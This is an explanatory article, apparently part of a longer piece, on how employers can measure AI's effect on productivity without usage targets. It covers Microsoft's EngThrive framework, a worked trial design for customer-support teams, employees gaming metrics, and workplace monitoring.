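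### Microsoft's framework for software teams

*EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete system covering tens of thousands of developers at Microsoft. It is independent of ActivTrak, although Microsoft also sells AI tools. The paper distinguishes a measure, which describes what is happening, from a metric, which is a measure with a target. An employer can therefore record token use without asking anyone to increase it.

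The system tracks speed, ease and quality. Speed is the time from the first plan for a feature until customers can use it. Ease is mainly the share of time developers spend creating something new rather than on maintenance and administration. For quality, Microsoft looks at how many pull requests a team completes per incident, such as an outage, and how quickly it brings incidents under control. An improvement in one area counts only if the other two don't get worse.

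Microsoft also checks that the improvement doesn't make work worse for staff. It surveys their satisfaction and counts "bad developer days", when interruptions, failed builds and similar problems pass a set threshold. By this count, 52% of developers' working days were bad.

Houck and colleagues give the example of the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, when pull requests per developer rose by more than 20% while 78% of developers said they felt burned out. A manager who looked only at output would have seen an improvement and missed the burnout.

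Houck and colleagues, unlike Wu, don't think anyone can measure productivity person by person, because it also depends on the system people work in. The JetBrains survey supports them. More than half of respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. A ranking of individuals makes the person who sends out a careless AI draft look more productive than the person who corrects it. A measure of the whole team's finished work would include what both people did.

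Microsoft's quality measure, pull requests per incident, is easy to game. A team can double it by splitting every pull request in two, without preventing any incidents. Houck and colleagues argue that gaming a well-chosen metric can be beneficial. For example, new employees who rush out a trivial first pull request still have to set up their tools and learn how the team works. Splitting pull requests has no such benefit.

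### Getting people to try AI without a target

An employer that drops its AI usage target may still worry that staff won't try the tools. In October 2026, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI described research by Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues, who spent nearly two years observing two similar divisions of a law firm with the same AI drafting tool. One manager presented the tool to paralegals as a way to produce documents faster. The other asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they would rather be doing, and gave them training and time each week to explore the tool. Paralegals in the second division used it 58% more and experimented with it 70% more.

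The researchers studied only two divisions, so they couldn't separate the effect of the manager's message from that of the training and free time. Karunakaran says employees see promises without support as "cheap talk".

The 58% figure measures usage, so it doesn't show whether clients got better contracts or paralegals went home earlier. But the study suggests that employers can get people to use AI more without ranking them or threatening their promotions.

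### Why AI's effect on profit is hard to see

*The state of AI in 2026*, published by the consultancy McKinsey in August 2026, reported that 37% of companies saw at least some effect of AI on operating profit. That share had not changed, although AI use had spread. Some of the other companies may get nothing from AI, while others may not have checked. According to ActivTrak, 80% of companies don't actively measure their return on AI.

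The benefit may also be too small to notice in company accounts. AI saves about 2.1% of all working hours, according to Harvard's tracker. If wages are 30% of a company's revenue, and the company cuts wage costs by the full value of the hours saved, it gains about 0.6% of revenue before paying for the tools. A change in prices or the loss of one large customer could easily hide a gain that small.

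Profit is a poor way to judge most AI projects, even though it is what the employer ultimately cares about. Changes are easier to detect in measures closer to the work, such as support cases or invoices.

### A comparison that employers can run

Most of this advice can be combined into a simple trial:

1. Before anyone gets the tool, choose one outcome and one check on its quality.
2. Record both for two or three months, along with the hours people actually work.
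3. Draw lots to decide which teams get the tool first.
4. Compare how much results changed in teams with the tool and in teams without it. Include everyone who had access, even those who ignored it.
5. Repeat the comparison after a few months, because early results may reflect the effort of learning.

Suppose a company tries an AI tool in half of its customer-support teams. Before the trial, both groups resolve 4.0 cases an hour, and customers reopen 10% of those cases because the problem wasn't fixed.

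| During the trial | Teams with the tool | Teams without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved per hour | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Share of cases reopened | 13% | 10% |
| Cases per hour that stay resolved | 4.00 | 3.87 |
| Hours worked per day | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Cases per day that stay resolved | 34 | 31 |

Teams with the tool went from 4.0 to 4.6 cases an hour, a gain of 0.6. The other teams gained 0.3, perhaps because customers had easier questions that season. The best estimate of the tool's effect is therefore the difference, 0.3 cases an hour, but a manager who looked only at the teams with the tool would report 0.6.

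Reopened cases reduce the gain further. With the tool, 87% of the 4.6 cases resolved each hour stay resolved, which leaves 4.00. Without it, 90% of 4.3 stay resolved, which leaves 3.87. The gain is then 0.13 cases an hour, or about 3%. If an employee costs $30 an hour, the tool is worth about $8 per eight-hour day, and the company loses money if it pays more than that.

Longer days can make the tool seem to raise productivity more than it does. Staff with the tool resolve three more cases a day, but two come from working an extra half-hour and one from working faster. If the extra half-hour is unpaid and the company divides cases by the eight scheduled hours, the gain appears to be 0.38 cases an hour, nearly three times the true figure.

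The company also needs enough teams to tell a real effect from chance. Suppose a team's rate typically changes by about 0.3 cases an hour from one quarter to the next for no clear reason. With one team in each group, a difference of 0.3 could easily be chance. With eight in each, the margin of error would still be about 0.3 either way, and halving it would take 32 in each. A small firm may only be able to detect large effects, and has reason to be sceptical of a vendor's case study based on one team.

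The trial will also understate what AI can do if staff in the teams without the tool secretly use their own chatbots. Finlayson suggests asking why people use unapproved tools before shutting the tools down, since they may meet a need that the company has missed. An anonymous question about unapproved use at the end of the trial would help the company interpret a disappointing result.

### Staff can game results too

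Outcome measures are also vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Success suggests replacing a target for 80% of developers to use AI weekly with one for cutting the average code review time from three days to one. Faster reviews are a useful goal, and the article presents the new target as one that doesn't require gaming. But reviewers can meet it by approving code they haven't read, so the employer would also have to track how many faults get through.

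Output targets can also lead to large AI bills. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of a company that told its developers to double the number of pull requests they completed. The developers did so, but AI spending rose at least 20-fold, so the AI cost of each pull request rose more than ninefold.

Rewarding results per dollar would discourage unnecessary AI use, but it may also reduce success on difficult tasks. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which language models played employees supervising an AI agent. Some were told to keep the agent working, and others to get a correct result cheaply. On software repairs, the cheaper approach cut average token use from 21,100 to 9,400 per task, with almost no change in overall success. On the hardest repairs, however, success fell from 39.8% to 25.0% because the simulated employees sometimes stopped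 too early.

A target based on a ratio, such as tasks completed per dollar of AI, can discourage difficult work. If someone completes ten tasks with $10 of AI, the score is one task per dollar. An eleventh task that costs $5 would lower the score to 0.73, even if it were worth $100 to the company. The employee would have a reason to skip it, though real employees might respond differently. The company would do better to look at the total value of the work minus its total cost.

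Xu and colleagues also propose sharing the value of good work with employees and fining them when they approve defective work. In their model, the fine works best when its expected cost equals the damage from the defect. If a defect costs $500 and the employer checks one job in ten, the fine has to be $5,000, which few employees would probably accept.

Most employers are safer not tying pay to the trial's results. Support staff whose bonuses depend on the number of cases resolved have a reason to close difficult cases early. They have less reason to do so if the company uses the figures only to decide whether to buy the tool.

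### Work without a clear output

Much office work is harder to count than support cases. Fletcher and Khan (2026) encountered this problem in *The Capability leap*. They evaluated AI assistants at the information company Thomson Reuters and found that time saved and adoption rates "weren't telling the full story".

*Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026) lists several measures that suit a wider range of jobs, including how long a task takes compared with before AI, error rates, quality ratings from supervisors or colleagues, and employees' own views of their productivity. Employees' own views are the least reliable of these, since the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

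Ratings are more trustworthy if the rater doesn't know who used AI. A law firm could take 50 contracts from lawyers with an AI tool and 50 from lawyers without it, remove the names, and ask senior lawyers to mark the errors in each. Senior lawyers' time is expensive, but the firm would only need to do this occasionally.

Measuring results will still miss some benefits. In the JetBrains survey, 59% of respondents said their AI-assisted work had produced experiments and learning without tangible value yet. A strategy team might use AI to reject a bad acquisition, which leaves nothing to count. For work like this, an employer may have to rely on managers' judgement and admit that it doesn't know how much AI helps, which even a precise usage figure wouldn't measure.

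### The "sweet spot" as a new usage target

ActivTrak's advice could lead to new usage targets. Its guide repeats the "sweet spot" of 7 to 10% of working hours and calls the amount of AI use "a variable to govern". The guide warns that the link with productivity describes ActivTrak's data and isn't a guarantee, but a busy manager may remember only the range.

A target of 7 to 10% would be more sensible than telling employees to use AI as much as possible, but it would still reward time in an application. A translator who usefully spends 30% of her day with AI would have to cut back, while a colleague at 1% could meet the target by leaving a chatbot open and typing something now and then.

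Farris goes further than the guide. She argues against rewarding consumption, but also calls defining "maturity targets" a leadership responsibility. She says most organisations should focus on the stage at which AI drafts text and does routine tasks. ActivTrak assigns people to stages by their AI use, so an employer that told managers to get 60% of staff to that stage would still be setting a usage target.

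Other refined measures can also be gamed. In *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)*, Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) propose a score from 0 to 1,000 that gives more credit for new, complex and independent AI work than for repetitive prompts. This makes it harder to game than a token count, but an employee could still ask an agent to invent varied and complicated tasks. Rajah and colleagues say the score does not replace testing whether AI raises productivity. Employers would do best to keep it out of performance reviews.

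### Monitoring and the remaining uses of usage counts

ActivTrak's approach also requires employers to monitor their staff. Finlayson says its software doesn't record keystrokes or use webcams, but many employees would still reasonably find it intrusive to have their application use recorded all day.

The September survey covered in *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI monitoring* (Cawley, 2026) found that nearly all workers want the law to require this disclosure. In November, Hale (2026) reported in *Now is the time for employers to be open* that employees say more bosses are using tracking software, and that such software isn't very effective. Workers who want disclosure don't necessarily accept monitoring, so an employer that discloses its monitoring addresses only part of their objection.

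Monitoring may also affect the hours it is supposed to measure, as Jiang and colleagues' findings on remote work suggest. An employee who knows that software records when she logs off may stay online longer to look committed.

The support trial could avoid most of this. The company's case system already records which cases staff resolve and which ones customers reopen. Staff could report their hours in a short anonymous survey for each team, including evening work on a phone, which desktop software might miss. People may misremember their hours, but the comparison still works if both groups make similar errors.

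Employers still have good reasons to count AI use. CIO's *Tokenmaxxing* (2026) points out that a tool can't pay for itself if nobody uses it. If a company buys 10,000 licences at $30 a month and 4,000 go unused, it can save $1.44 million a year by cancelling them. Usage counts also help interpret a trial. If hardly anyone in the teams given the tool opened it, finding no effect reveals little about the tool.

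They can also reveal a need for training. Without needing to rank anyone, ActivTrak traced its rising Anthropic bill to employees using AI to rewrite emails, then wrote a guide to choosing a suitable model for each task.

Team totals are enough for most of these purposes. An employer that finds almost no AI use in its legal department can ask the lawyers why. They may need training, or they may have tried the tool and found that checking its citations took longer than doing the research themselves.
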